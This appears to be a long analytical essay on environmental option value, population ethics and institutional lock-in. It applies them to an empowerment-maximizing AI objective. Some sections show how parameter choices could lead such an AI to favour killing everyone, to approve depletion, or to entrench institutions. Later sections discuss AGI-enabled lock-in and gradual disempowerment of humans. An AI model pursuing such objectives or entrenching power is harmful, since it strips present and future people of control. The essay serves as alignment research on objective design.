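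Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give the general formula. If $B_0$ is the later benefit of an intact site and $B_1$ the later benefit of a cleared one, then

$$\text{quasi-option value}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(B_0,B_1)\big]-\max\big(\mathbb{E}[B_0],\,\mathbb{E}[B_1]\big)$$

The first term is the average result when people choose after learning, and the second is the better average result they can get by choosing without learning. The difference is never negative, because people can always ignore what they learn, and the difference doesn't depend on anyone disliking risk.

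Quasi-option value raises the immediate gain needed to justify clearing the site. If nobody will learn anything, clearing now is better whenever the immediate gain exceeds 2, because an intact site is worth 10 on average and a cleared one 8. If the research will settle the matter, the immediate gain must exceed 6.

According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn more. If people could restore a cleared site for free, they would clear it at once, collect the 3 and choose later, for a total of 17. If the intact site were certain to be worth 10, there would be nothing to learn. The information must also be good enough to change somebody's decision. A study that is right seven times in ten has a quasi-option value of only 1, and keeping the site then ties with clearing it at 11. A study that is right six times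 in ten has no quasi-option value, because even after a discouraging result the intact site would still be worth 8 on average, the same as a cleared one.

*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that quasi-option value differs from what decision theorists usually call the value of information. The usual value is how much better the best plan does with information than without it. In the example that is 14 minus 11, or 3, because a planner without research would clear the site. If clearing yielded 7 now instead of 3, the planner would clear the site whether or not research was coming, so the information would be worth nothing. The quasi-option value would still be 4, because it is the value of information on the condition that people preserve the site for now. Hanemann added that some of his conclusions change when people can clear part of a site instead of all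 or none of it.

Investors use a related idea called real-option value, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out in their 1994 book on investment under uncertainty. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the two ideas are connected. Real-option value is the difference between the value of being able to wait and the value of having to decide now or never. In the site example it is 3, because being able to wait gives 14 and the best now-or-never decision gives 11.

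The real-option value can include gains that don't come from learning. Suppose that clearing the site costs 1 now and brings 8 later, and that the intact site is equally likely to prove worth 12 or 0. The best now-or-never decision is to clear the site, which gives 7. Waiting for the research gives 10 on average, so the real-option value is 3. But people who waited could get 8 without any research, by clearing the site later and avoiding the present cost, so the quasi-option value is only 2. An AI that used the real-option value to measure the value of what later people will learn would overstate it.

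### An estimate for wild corn

Fisher and Hanemann calculated a quasi-option value for a real place, the mountains of Jalisco in Mexico, though they had to assume much of the data. In the 1970s, a deliberate search there found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year. Farmers have to replant ordinary corn annually, so a perennial variety could save them seed and labour. Fisher and Krutilla had estimated the saving at roughly \$4 billion a year in the United States. Anyone who had cleared the area before the search would have destroyed the plant without knowing it existed.

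Fisher and Hanemann used simplified supply and demand curves for American corn to estimate the benefit of a successful new variety. The variety would make corn cheaper to supply, and the benefit would be the combined gain to farmers and consumers. They put this gain at \$6.82 billion in the best case and assumed a 25% chance of any gain. They assumed that developing the land would have a future benefit of up to \$7 billion and a 10% chance of a loss.

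On average, the future benefit of development was \$3.11 billion and that of preservation was \$0.76 billion. The quasi-option value was \$0.33 billion, so people should develop the land only if doing so brings at least that much more in the present than preserving it. A planner who ignored the chance of learning would develop it for any present gain.

Fisher and Hanemann's assumptions imply that preservation would be the better choice about one time in five, and the \$0.33 billion is what people gain on average from being able to choose it in those cases. The estimate depends heavily on the 25% chance of a gain, which they assumed. With a 5% chance, the same method gives about \$0.1 billion. They admitted to "cheating", since they already knew the plant existed. Their calculation is best read as a demonstration of the method.

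They also suggested asking a planner directly how much information would be worth if the land stayed undeveloped until it arrived. The answer could depend on whether the planner was asked what they would pay for the information or what they would accept to go without it.

### When expecting to learn is no reason for caution

Preventing harm can be irreversible too, because people may not be able to recover the money they spend on it. Suppose a chemical is equally likely to do damage of 16 or none. A filter that prevents the damage costs 6 now, or 10 after research has shown whether the chemical is harmful. If no research is coming, people should buy the filter now, because 6 is less than the average damage of 8. If research is coming, they should wait and buy the filter only if the chemical proves harmful, which costs 5 on average. Here the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay prevention.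 If people could resell an unneeded filter for the full 6, buying it now would cost only 3 on average, so they should not wait.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) report in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that Charles Kolstad made this point about climate policy in 1996. A country that invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low can't quickly get its money back. Irreversible damage to nature is a reason to spend more on prevention now, while irreversible investment is a reason to spend less, so an AI that counted only the damage would spend too much.

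Learning can also favour less prevention when no money is at risk. In 1980, Larry Epstein showed that Arrow, Fisher and Henry's results came from special cases, and he derived conditions under which the effect holds and others under which it reverses. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither set of conditions. They then added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an empirical climate model and found that, for most parameter values, countries should cut emissions less now if they expect better information later.

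Clearing the site affects the next generation only by taking away a choice, but pollution builds up and can also make that generation poorer whatever it chooses. Gollier and colleagues modeled people using a good that may later turn out to be toxic, to find out whether economics supports the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration states this principle as a rule that scientific uncertainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective protection from serious and irreversible damage.

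Better information has two opposite effects in their model. It lets later people adapt, so they are better off on average and the present generation has less reason to hold back. It also makes later people's situation more variable, because they will act boldly on good news and cautiously on bad news, which gives the present generation a reason to be careful. For the most common type of utility function, better information justifies more caution now only if relative risk aversion, which equals the economists' eta in this model, is below 1. Estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100.

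Under an empowerment objective, learning loosens restrictions. With one person per generation and $\xi=\rho=1$, the economists' eta is again $1+\eta$, which is above 1 for the positive $\eta$ that Heitzig and Potham recommend. With $\eta=1$ and no discount, their measure matches one of the cases that Gollier and colleagues simulated.

Suppose that each of two generations can reach 100 goals anyway, and that each unit of a substance adds one goal for the generation that uses it. Each unit still in the environment will prove to cost the second generation either 0.8 or 1.15 goals, with equal chance, and 90% of what the first generation uses will still be there. Solving the model gives the amount that the AI would allow the first generation:

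| What later people can do | Units the first generation may use |
|---|---|
| Learn nothing | 2.9 |
| Learn more, and remove the substance | 4.0 |
| Learn more, but not remove it | 3.1 |

In this table, "learn more" means that research will shift the odds from even to 70–30 one way or the other. The prospect of learning makes the AI more permissive, and irreversibility offsets most, but not all, of this effect.

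A later paper, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007), concludes that the case for extra caution holds more widely than economists had generally recognized, but that it fails when people strongly dislike uneven well-being over time. The parameter $\eta$ expresses the same dislike for uneven power, so a designer who raises $\eta$ to make the AI careful could weaken one of the AI's reasons for care.

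### Information compared with options

A measure of power counts the next generation's choice about the site even if that generation will know nothing more than people know today. The table returns to the site that yields 3 now if cleared:

| What research will reveal | Average worth if people wait | Quasi-option value | Decision that gives the higher value | Later person's goals for the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
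| Its true worth | 14 | 4 | Wait | 2 |
| An answer that is right 70% of the time | 11 | 1 | Tie | 2 |
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | Clear now | 2 |

The last column counts the goals "keep it" and "clear it", and its value is the same in every row. Once the site is cleared, only one of those goals can still be achieved.

Suppose an AI that maximizes empowerment must decide whether to allow a site to be cleared. The present person can reach 100 goals if the AI protects the site and more if it allows clearing. The later person can reach 100 goals unrelated to the site, plus two if it is intact or one if it isn't. With $\eta=1$ and no discount, the AI forbids clearing if it would give the present person less than about one extra goal. That threshold doesn't depend on what people will learn or what is at stake. If the site might be worth 2,000 instead of 20, an AI that maximized value would give up almost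 any present gain to keep it, while an AI that counted goals would still give up only about one goal.

The options an AI counts can also add up without anyone using them. If ten later generations could each clear the site but none did, the AI would still forbid clearing now unless clearing gave the present person about 11 extra goals. The quasi-option value would be zero if nobody was going to learn anything.

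A quasi-option value of zero doesn't by itself justify clearing the site. If the intact site were worth 12 on average instead of 10, keeping it would be better even without research. Fisher and Krutilla expect the relative worth of wild places to rise, because technology makes manufactured goods more plentiful but can't make more wilderness. They also treat any reduction in people's options as a loss of welfare in itself, which is close to the idea behind measures of power.

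The two approaches agree more closely if the thing to be learned is what later people will want. Suppose a woman born in 2100 will want exactly one of 16 possible outcomes. Nobody alive today has any idea which, but she will certainly know once she grows up. She can have what she wants if all 16 remain possible, but people choosing for her now would be right only one time in 16, so the quasi-option value is 15/16. Ruling out eight of the outcomes lowers the quasi-option value to 7/16 and her power from 4 bits to 3.

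For an AI that does not guess people's goals, counting options is a rough substitute for quasi-option value. It is a poor substitute when there is good evidence about what people will want. If almost nobody will ever want a marsh turned into a car park, being able to convert it has little quasi-option value, but the AI still gives that goal as much weight as any other.

Learning can also raise people's power when they need knowledge to reach a goal. Suppose a medicinal plant grows in one of two valleys and people have time to search only one. Without information they find it half the time, so with $\zeta=2$ the goal adds 0.25 to the sum used to calculate their power. A study that identifies the right valley raises this to 1. Discovering that the plant is worth reaching would not raise their measured power.

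Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to delay some irreversible acts because people make mistakes. In their example, a person chooses the wrong one of two orders one time in ten. If the AI obeys at once, the person's capability for the goal they intended is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, that rises to 0.96, even after a small penalty for the delay. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, so the AI asks once and obeys as soon as the person confirms. Here the wait is short and the person who waits provides the information, whereas people who wait while an AI protects a site for later generations may never see the result.

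### Years that the living lose

People also can't recover the time they lose while they wait. In the site example, the present generation gives up 3 so that the next one can choose well, and nobody can compensate it later, just as nobody can compensate Rawls's early savers.

Suppose an AI closes the site for 25 years while research continues, and two people each want to farm there. A woman of 20 can still do so at 45. If her personal discount factor is 0.99 a year, her capability for that goal falls from 1 to 0.78, and with $\zeta=2$ the goal adds 0.61 to her sum instead of 1. A man of 70 will probably be dead before the site reopens, so he loses the goal altogether, as he would if the closure were permanent.

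The living may also have options that waiting would destroy. If clearing the site would pay for a village school, children who miss their schooling may never make it up, and nobody yet knows what they would have done with it. Keeping that chance open for them also has quasi-option value, and a planner who adds quasi-option value only for the site would leave this out. In the example, keeping the site is better than clearing it by 3, so an option for the living with a quasi-option value above 3 would reverse the decision.

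The length of the wait matters as well. Suppose that waiting for the research gives a total of 14, however long it takes, while clearing the site gives 3 for each generation that would otherwise wait and 8 for everyone after that. If the research takes one generation, clearing gives 11, so waiting is better. If it takes two, clearing also gives 14 and the plans tie. If it takes three, clearing gives 17 and is the better plan.

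An AI that restricts people until they learn more should therefore say what it expects them to learn, by when, and which finding would lead it to lift the restriction. This reason for the restriction ends when the research finishes or fails. An AI that restricts people to preserve the options it counts has no such end point, because an unused option counts as much in the next generation as in this one.

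## Whether people can be deprived of control if others would have lived instead

An AI that protects a site for later people also changes who those people will be. Couples who would have met while clearing it never meet, others have their children a month later, and after a few generations a different population lives nearby. If the AI had let people clear the site, the people living nearby generations later would have had fewer choices. But those people would never have lived if the site had stayed intact, so it is hard to name anybody whom the clearing would have deprived of control. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

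### A loss that nobody suffers

Parfit (1984) claims in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, that if a person's parents had not conceived them within a month of when they did, a different egg or sperm would have produced somebody else. Large policies change when many children are conceived, and Parfit asks how many people could truly say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

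Others had noticed the difficulty earlier. Robert Adams argued in 1972 that God would wrong nobody by creating a world less good than the best, since its inhabitants would not have existed in the best one. In 1978, Thomas Schwartz concluded that the living owe their distant descendants no lasting benefits, because a policy meant to benefit them would lead to other people existing instead. In *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, Gregory Kavka pointed out that small differences in the conditions of procreation can easily change who will exist. He imagined a couple who accept \$50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child's life is still worth living, and without the contract the couple would almost certainly have had a different child or none.

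In Parfit's best-known case, a community chooses between conserving its resources and depleting them. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. The people who live in the worse period would never have existed if the community had conserved, so if their lives are worth living, depletion seems to have harmed none of them.

The same thing happens with control. Suppose that 1,000 people live in a valley now and 1,000 will live there in 250 years. If the living conserve the valley, everybody in both groups can reach 8 goals, or 3 bits of control. If they deplete it, they can reach 9 goals themselves, but the people in 250 years can reach only 2, or 1 bit. Ruth, who is born into the depleted valley, has two bits less than the people who would have lived there under conservation, but she hasn't lost them, because she would not have existed under conservation.

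The claim that being born can be bad for someone is in one way harder to defend for control than for happiness. Many philosophers accept that a life can be so miserable that creating it is bad for the person who lives it. But in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 measure, nobody's power falls below 0 bits, so no life can have negative control. Someone who never exists has no control to lose, so being born with almost no choices can't count as a loss of control, even for Kavka's slave child.

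Some choices harm future people without changing who is born, so they don't raise the problem. In another of Parfit's cases, a technician neglects to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later leaking radiation kills and injures thousands of people. Checking the tank would not have changed who was born, so those people are worse off because of him. An AI that skips a safety inspection can therefore deprive particular future people of control in the ordinary sense. The problem does arise for an AI that shapes a country's energy policy, because the policy changes who will be born.

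### Whether Ruth has a complaint

David Boonin, in a 2014 book on the nonidentity problem, accepts that depletion wrongs nobody and is not wrong. He thinks people resist this conclusion because a low quality of life is usually a sign that somebody has made a person worse off, and they overlook how unusual these cases are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* replies that people who have had this distinction clearly in mind since Parfit still think depletion is wrong. Most courts reason as Boonin does when a child with a genetic disorder sues a doctor whose negligence led the parents to conceive that child instead of another. They reject the claim because the negligence did not make the child worse off.

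An AI built on Boonin's answer would compare plans only by their effects on people who exist under both. In the valley, those are the people now living. Depletion gives each of them a ninth goal, so the AI would choose depletion even if the later inhabitants had no choices at all. It would also help Kavka's couple with their contract, since \$50,000 widens their options. The AI would still count some harms to future people. In Heyd's example, a man who buries broken glass in a wood before he conceives a child may not make that child worse off, but he may hurt a neighbour's child who would have existed anyway. After two centuries, though, few people would exist under both plans.

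Other philosophers argue that a choice can wrong Ruth without making her worse off. In 1986, James Woodward discussed an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everybody aboard, so the refusal saves Smith's life, but it still violates his rights. Similarly, Kavka's slave child could have a right not to be a slave. Parfit objected that somebody who is glad to be alive may have waived such a right, much as we presume that an unconscious patient consents to urgent surgery. The account also seems to imply that an enslaved couple who cannot escape do wrong if they have a child, since the child will be a slave, but it is hard to believe that they do.

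Seana Shiffrin argues that harm doesn't depend on a comparison with an alternative life. On her view, someone hit on the head by a gold bar dropped from the sky as a gift has been harmed, even if the gold more than makes up for it. Lukas Meyer and others hold that a choice harms a person if it causes them to fall below a decent level, whatever would have happened otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes the danger in terms of options, which suits a measure of control: the living may leave later people with an inadequate range of options, unless those people have, and can afford, the technology to adapt.

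A designer could write this as a sum of shortfalls:

$$\sum_{h}\max\big(0,\;c-I_h\big)$$

Here $I_h$ is person $h$'s power in bits and $c$ is the threshold. If $c$ is 2 bits, each later inhabitant of the depleted valley is 1 bit short, for a total shortfall of 1,000 bits, while conservation has no shortfall. The AI would choose conservation. But if depletion left the later people with 5 goals instead of 2, the total shortfall would be zero, and the AI would give no weight to the loss of three goals out of every eight.

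The case of the enslaved couple shows a worse fault. Their child would have 0 bits and add 2 to the total shortfall, so an AI that minimized the total would have a reason to discourage oppressed people from having children. It would also rank a world with no people above one in which a single person fell short. Defenders of rights can reply that the couple also have rights, including the right to have children, but then the formula needs a second term, and somebody must decide how to weigh the two rights against each other.

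Caspar Hare argued in 2007 that a choice can be worse for whoever fills a role. Ruth has no fewer choices than she would otherwise have had, but "the woman who lives at the mill in 250 years" does, because under conservation that description would have fit somebody else, who would have had more choices. This fits well with Brown Weiss's image of each generation as a trustee, since a trustee has duties to the beneficiaries, whoever they turn out to be. Clark Wolf goes further in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, arguing that identity is vague enough that the same child could have been born either impaired or healthy.

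Parfit rejected the appeal to roles because no familiar moral principle leads from "the person at the mill is worse off" to the conclusion that somebody has done wrong. Wolf's looser notion of identity may be plausible for a child conceived two months later, but it is much harder to believe that a man's first child would have been the same person with a different mother.

Melinda Roberts argues that before the choice, Ruth's chance of existing is minute under either plan, because nobody can foresee the exact moment of any conception in her ancestry. If the two chances are equal, her expected control is three times as great under conservation, because she would have 3 bits instead of 1 if she lived. Critics object that such a small expected loss can't explain why depletion seems so wrong. An AI that added up these losses for everybody who might have been born would get 2,000 bits, exactly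 the difference in total control between the two later populations. But it would have to count an enormous number of people who will never exist.

### Counting people without asking who they are

Parfit's own proposal, which he calls Q, does not require that anyone be made worse off. If the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome whose people are worse off is worse. Applied to control, this means that an outcome where 1,000 people have 1 bit each is worse than one where 1,000 other people have 3 bits each, and the AI can conclude this without finding anyone who lost two bits.

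Heitzig and Potham's main measure follows the same idea. Their Anonymity axiom makes present aggregate power depend only on how many people have each level of power, regardless of who they are. If we treat each population in the valley as one moment, with $\xi=\eta=1$ and no discount, conservation adds $1000/8$ for the living and the same for the later people, which totals 250. Depletion adds $1000/9$ and $1000/2$, which totals 611. Conservation has the smaller total, so it ranks higher.

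The measure disregards who people are, but it discounts their control according to when they live. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, conservation ranks higher only if the later population lives within about 330 years. With a factor of 0.9, the limit is about 30 years. So even if the measure seems to solve the non-identity problem, discounting could still give the control of Ruth's predecessors too little weight to affect the ranking.

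Another of Parfit's cases shows a drawback of anonymity. One medical programme treats pregnant women so that their children are born healthy. The other persuades women with a temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving, so that different, healthy children are born. If the programmes prevent the same number of impairments, Parfit thinks they are equally worthwhile. Many people feel there is an extra reason to choose the treatment, because it helps a child who will exist anyway. An AI with an anonymous measure would rank the two programmes equally whenever the children ended up with the same choices.

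### Scoring whole lives first

The alternative formula in the appendix to the 2026 paper starts from each person's lifetime power, $L_h$, and adds up the people afterwards:

$$L_h=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_{rh}^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta I_h(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho},\qquad L'=-\log_2\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}}2^{-\xi L_h}$$

The factor $\gamma_{rh}$ sets the weight of person $h$'s later power. If the list of people is fixed, everyone has the same discount, and $\xi=\eta=\rho=1$, both orders of summation give the same score, because a table has the same total whether it is added by rows or by columns. Changing a parameter can make the scores differ.

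Suppose Ana and Ben are both alive at two moments, and at each moment one has 3 bits and the other has 1 bit. In one plan they take turns having 3 bits, and in the other Ben always has 1 bit. Let $\xi=2$ and $\eta=\rho=1$, without a discount. The main measure gives both plans 0.91, because it scores each moment the same regardless of who has fewer choices. The lifetime measure gives 0.36 to the first plan and −0.09 to the second. This is a strong point in favour of the lifetime measure, since having few choices for a lifetime is worse than having few for a short period.

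To see this, though, the AI must know that Ben is the same person from one moment to the next. It therefore needs a list of individuals to track, and the non-identity problem returns as the question of whom to include.

Each person's sum starts at the present moment, so the sum for someone born in 250 years begins with 250 years of no control. If those years count as 0 bits and $\gamma_{rh}$ is 0.99 per year, then having 3 bits of control instead of 1 for 80 years changes that person's total by less than 2%. To avoid this, a designer would have to start each person's sum at birth.

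With that correction, and with each life in the valley reduced to a single step, the result depends on who is on the list. The table gives the sum that the AI tries to minimize, again with $\xi=\eta=\rho=1$. People on the list who never exist count as having 0 bits.

| People on the list | Conservation | Depletion | Plan the AI prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who exist under both plans | 125 | 111 | Depletion |
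| Those who exist under the plan in question | 250 | 611 | Conservation |
| Those who exist under either plan | 1,250 | 1,611 | Conservation |

Boonin's answer is to list only the people who exist under both plans. If the AI instead lists everyone who exists under the plan in question, it makes the same choice as it would using the main measure.

If the sum includes everybody who might exist, somebody who is never born adds 1 to it, as much as a living person with no choices. Creating a person with two goals therefore lowers the sum by 0.5, while cutting a living person from eight goals to two raises it by only 0.375. So the AI would make that cut if doing so brought one extra person with two goals into the world. This resembles what Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion" about well-being, that an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller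 population of very happy people.

Heitzig and Potham give pragmatic reasons for adding up power across people first. For example, it lets a designer treat aggregate power at each moment as a reward for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They don't discuss the non-identity problem, though avoiding it may be the best reason for this order.

### More people, each with more control, and a lower score

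The valley had 1,000 later inhabitants under either plan. Most large choices also change how many people there will be. If $N$ people have equal power $I$, the formula for present aggregate power reduces to

$$P=-\log_2\big(N\,2^{-\xi I}\big)=\xi I-\log_2 N$$

With $\xi=1$, each doubling of the population lowers $P$ by one bit, and everyone must be able to reach twice as many goals to offset this. One million people with 3 bits each have $P=-16.9$. Four million people with 4 bits each have $P=-17.9$, so they rank lower even though each can reach 16 goals instead of 8. The world's population rose from about 2.5 billion in 1950 to 8 billion in 2022. If power were divided equally among the people alive at each date, 2022 would rank above 1950 only if each person could reach more than 3.2 times as many goals.

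A higher $\xi$ gives more weight to each person's bits relative to the number of people. The two populations in the example tie at $\xi=2$, and the larger one scores higher when $\xi$ is above 2. But the empty world's $P$ is infinite for every $\xi$ when the list contains only the people alive at each moment.

Heitzig and Potham's soft choice rule doesn't protect people here. An action that certainly kills everybody at once has an expected sum of zero, so the AI would always choose it. The AI would also favor actions that only risk killing everybody. With $\beta_r=5$ and $\rho=1$, it would be 1.7 times as likely to choose an action with a 10% chance of immediately killing everybody as an otherwise identical safe one.

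Neither of their papers recommends letting the list of people change. If a designer let it change, the 2025 version by Heitzig and Potham would have the same fault, because it also sums over people without dividing by how many there are.

### Where the penalty for existing comes from

The empty world scores so well because of an axiom that Heitzig and Potham call Disempowerment Focus. It requires that adding a person with unlimited power leaves $P$ unchanged. They want an AI to attend to people with little control and to give people no weight in the limit of unlimited power.

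The other axioms allow each person to contribute $-(2^{-\xi I}+b)$ to the total, where $b$ is any constant, and Disempowerment Focus sets $b$ to zero. Someone with unlimited power then contributes zero, the same as somebody who doesn't exist, and everyone else contributes a negative amount. Since every real person has limited power, each one lowers the total. Under a matching axiom for time, adding a final moment of unlimited power leaves the score unchanged, which is why a shorter history scores better.

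But the constant $b$ doesn't serve the axiom's stated purpose. If two outcomes contain the same number of people, $b$ adds the same amount to both, so a designer can change it without affecting their ranking. The shape of $2^{-\xi I}$ already favours the powerless.

One choice is to set a critical level $c$, at which a person's existence counts as neither good nor bad. Each person then contributes

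$$2^{-\xi c}-2^{-\xi I}$$

With $\xi=1$ and $c=2$ bits, the four million people with 4 bits each score 750,000, the million with 3 bits each score 125,000 and the empty world scores zero, which is a sensible order. The total can now be negative, so the designer has to give up the outer logarithm. Totals for different moments can still be added together if $\eta=1$, but other values of $\eta$ no longer work because they would require raising a negative number to a power.

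The critical level also brings familiar problems from population ethics. Fifteen million people with 2.1 bits each, or just over four goals, would outrank a million people with unlimited power, which is the repugnant conclusion again. Below the critical level, adding 21 people with 1.8 bits each lowers the score by 0.78, while adding one person with no choices lowers it by 0.75, so the AI would rather create the person with no choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gustaf Arrhenius raised a parallel objection to the critical-level view of well-being and named it the "sadistic conclusion". Like the threshold for complaints, a critical level also gives the AI a reason to discourage births among people who have little.

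Dividing the sum by the number of people removes the effect of population size, since $P$ then equals $\xi I$ for any population with equal power. But a single survivor with slightly more options than people have today would then score higher than all eight billion of them. Parfit's objection to averages also applies. If everybody has 0.1 bits, adding people with 0.2 bits raises the average, although it only adds people with almost no control.

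The safest fix is probably to keep the AI from deciding how many people there should be. The designer could take the number of births in each year from an outside forecast, which the AI treats as fixed, and have the AI score each plan by how much control it would leave to that many people. Every comparison would then be between populations of equal size, so Parfit's principle would apply and the constant $b$ would drop out. Anyone the AI's actions killed would still be counted, with 0 bits, for as long as they would otherwise have lived, so killing could never raise the score.

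Under this rule, the AI would still have some reason to leave decisions about children to the people concerned, because "have a child" and "have no child" would both be among their possible goals. But the reason is weak. Someone who can reach 1,000 goals loses only 0.0014 bits if the AI takes one away, which would do little to deter an AI that had a use for putting contraceptives in the water supply. A designer would need a separate ban on interfering with people's fertility. The forecast would also need review. Otherwise, if people chose to have fewer children than it predicted, the AI would keep asking living people to save for people who will never be born.

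## Whether ignoring future people leads to lock-in

Some living people want a border, a religion or a constitution to stay the same forever. In an empowerment objective, this is one more goal a person might have. "Nobody can ever amend this constitution" comes true on the day the lock takes effect, so if it is on the list of goals, the AI gives it nearly full weight. The harm falls on people who live later under a lock-in, a state of society that they cannot change even if they want to.

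### One more goal for the living

Suppose that one person lives in each generation and can reach eight goals. Entrenching an institution would let the living person reach a ninth goal but limit everyone after her to four. An AI that counts only the living person's control would entrench the institution.

An AI that counts every generation has to weigh the two effects. In Heitzig and Potham's measure with $\xi=\eta=1$, a lower sum means more power. If $g$ is the discount factor per generation, entrenchment changes the sum by

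$$-\left(\frac18-\frac19\right)+\left(\frac14-\frac18\right)\left(g+g^2+\dots\right)=-\frac{1}{72}+\frac18\cdot\frac{g}{1-g}$$

This is negative only if $g$ is below 1/10, which is about 0.91 per year. The threshold depends on how much later people lose:

| Goals each later person can reach under the institution | The AI entrenches it if the yearly discount factor is below |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.97 |
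| 4 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.85 |

Heitzig and Potham do not apply their formula to institutions. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, their AI would refuse all three. With a factor of 0.9, it would halve the options of everyone in the future to give one person a ninth goal.

The AI might only give her the power to entrench the institution, without knowing whether she will use it. If she is equally likely to want any of the nine goals, there is a one-in-nine chance that she will. The threshold for the middle row then rises to 0.97, so it takes less impatience to give her the power than to use it.

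Generations overlap, which protects people even from an AI that counts only those now alive. If entrenchment lets a woman of 60 achieve nine goals instead of eight for 20 years, but leaves a newborn able to achieve only four instead of eight for 80 years, the child's loss counts 36 times as much as the woman's gain. The danger comes from arrangements that do little harm until everyone now alive has died.

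An institution may also collapse before it has bound many generations. If it has a probability $p$ of surviving from each generation to the next, $p$ multiplies $g$ in the formula. With no discount, an AI that counts every generation would entrench the institution only if $p$ were below 0.1, so the AI's decision barely depends on a forecast of how long institutions last.

The harm an AI would do by ignoring future people depends partly on how long institutions last. An institution with a 90% chance of surviving each handover between generations binds nine later generations on average. At 99.99%, it binds almost 10,000, which would span about 250,000 years at 25 years each.

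### How advanced AI could make institutions last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence would make survival chances of the second kind possible. They define an important feature of the long-term future as locked in at some moment if there was notable uncertainty about it before and much less afterwards.

The first is to preserve the institution's aims exactly. Readers of a written constitution have to guess what its authors would have thought about a new problem, but they could ask a stored AI system that understands the authors' intentions. Keeping several copies protects the stored system from damage. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and at each check the majority version replaces any copy that differs. With three copies, the majority is wrong in about three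 of every 10,000 checks. With five, it is wrong in about one of every 100,000.

The institution must then keep acting on those aims. Human officials have ambitions of their own, and even an AI system might change its values as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an original copy of the AI for every important decision, telling it only what it needs to know, and comparing the answers of several copies. They think this would probably keep its values from changing, but they are less sure of this step than of the others. The plan also works only if people learn how to reliably give AI systems the aims they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do.

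Finally, the institution must survive its enemies. If most of the world's economic and military powers backed it, it could use loyal AI systems to stop anyone else from building comparable weapons or a rival institution. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that it could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could tolerate complete stagnation. They also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years. These claims are about what people could build and provide little evidence about whether anyone will.

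In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, roughly the spread between the good and bad outcomes that still seem possible, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. The figure is his own judgment, and he says he isn't confident the events behind it will happen.

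One of his reasons is that rulers don't need a permanent system at the start. A government that can hold power for ten years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If a regime has a 10% chance of falling in every decade, its chance of lasting 10,000 years is practically zero. But if it has a 10% chance of falling in each period, and the periods start at ten years and keep doubling, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, which cover 10,230 years.

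Lock-in can happen without a dictator. MacAskill suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. An AI that counted only living people's control would have little reason to object to such a claim, because most of the people shut out would be born long afterwards.

Finnveden's most troubling case is a population that likes its regime because it was designed to like it. Future rulers might choose the preferences of the AI systems they build, and perhaps of children too, so nobody would need to be forced to obey. This is lock-in by Finnveden's definition, but the empowerment measure would probably miss it. It is based on what a citizen could achieve if she wanted to replace the ruler, averaged over all the goals that other citizens might have. The AI would therefore conclude that she had a fair chance of finding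 allies, even if all her neighbours adored the ruler.

### Losing influence step by step

Lock-in may also happen without anyone intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger comes from many small decisions to replace people with AI. Economies and states now serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work instead, people lose the wages they spend, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

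The pressures reinforce each other. Voters might pass laws to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from AI could use their growing wealth to influence the laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

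An AI that updates its list of people at each birth and death could approve every step of such a process. Suppose that each new form of automation gives the person then alive one extra goal but halves the number that the next generation starts with. The first person can reach nine goals instead of eight. The second starts with four and reaches five, the third reaches three and the fourth two. The AI approves each step because it compares only what the present person would have with and without it. The fourth person ends up with a quarter of the options that the first began with, although no one chose that result.

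Heitzig and Potham cite gradual disempowerment as a reason for their work, so it would be odd to give their AI a list that allowed it. They also recognize that their AI might add to the problem, for example by doing research and reporting the results to people who cannot understand them, and so gaining more power than they do. To limit people's dependence on the AI, they suggest having it assume that it might start acting at random at any time, which gives it a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

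Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual loss of control include only feedback that makes matters worse. People strike, organize, vote and change their minds, and different political systems adopt technology at different speeds, so a decline may split into several paths, reverse or end in open conflict. Expectations can also change the outcome, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. People who expect to lose control may act well before they lose it.

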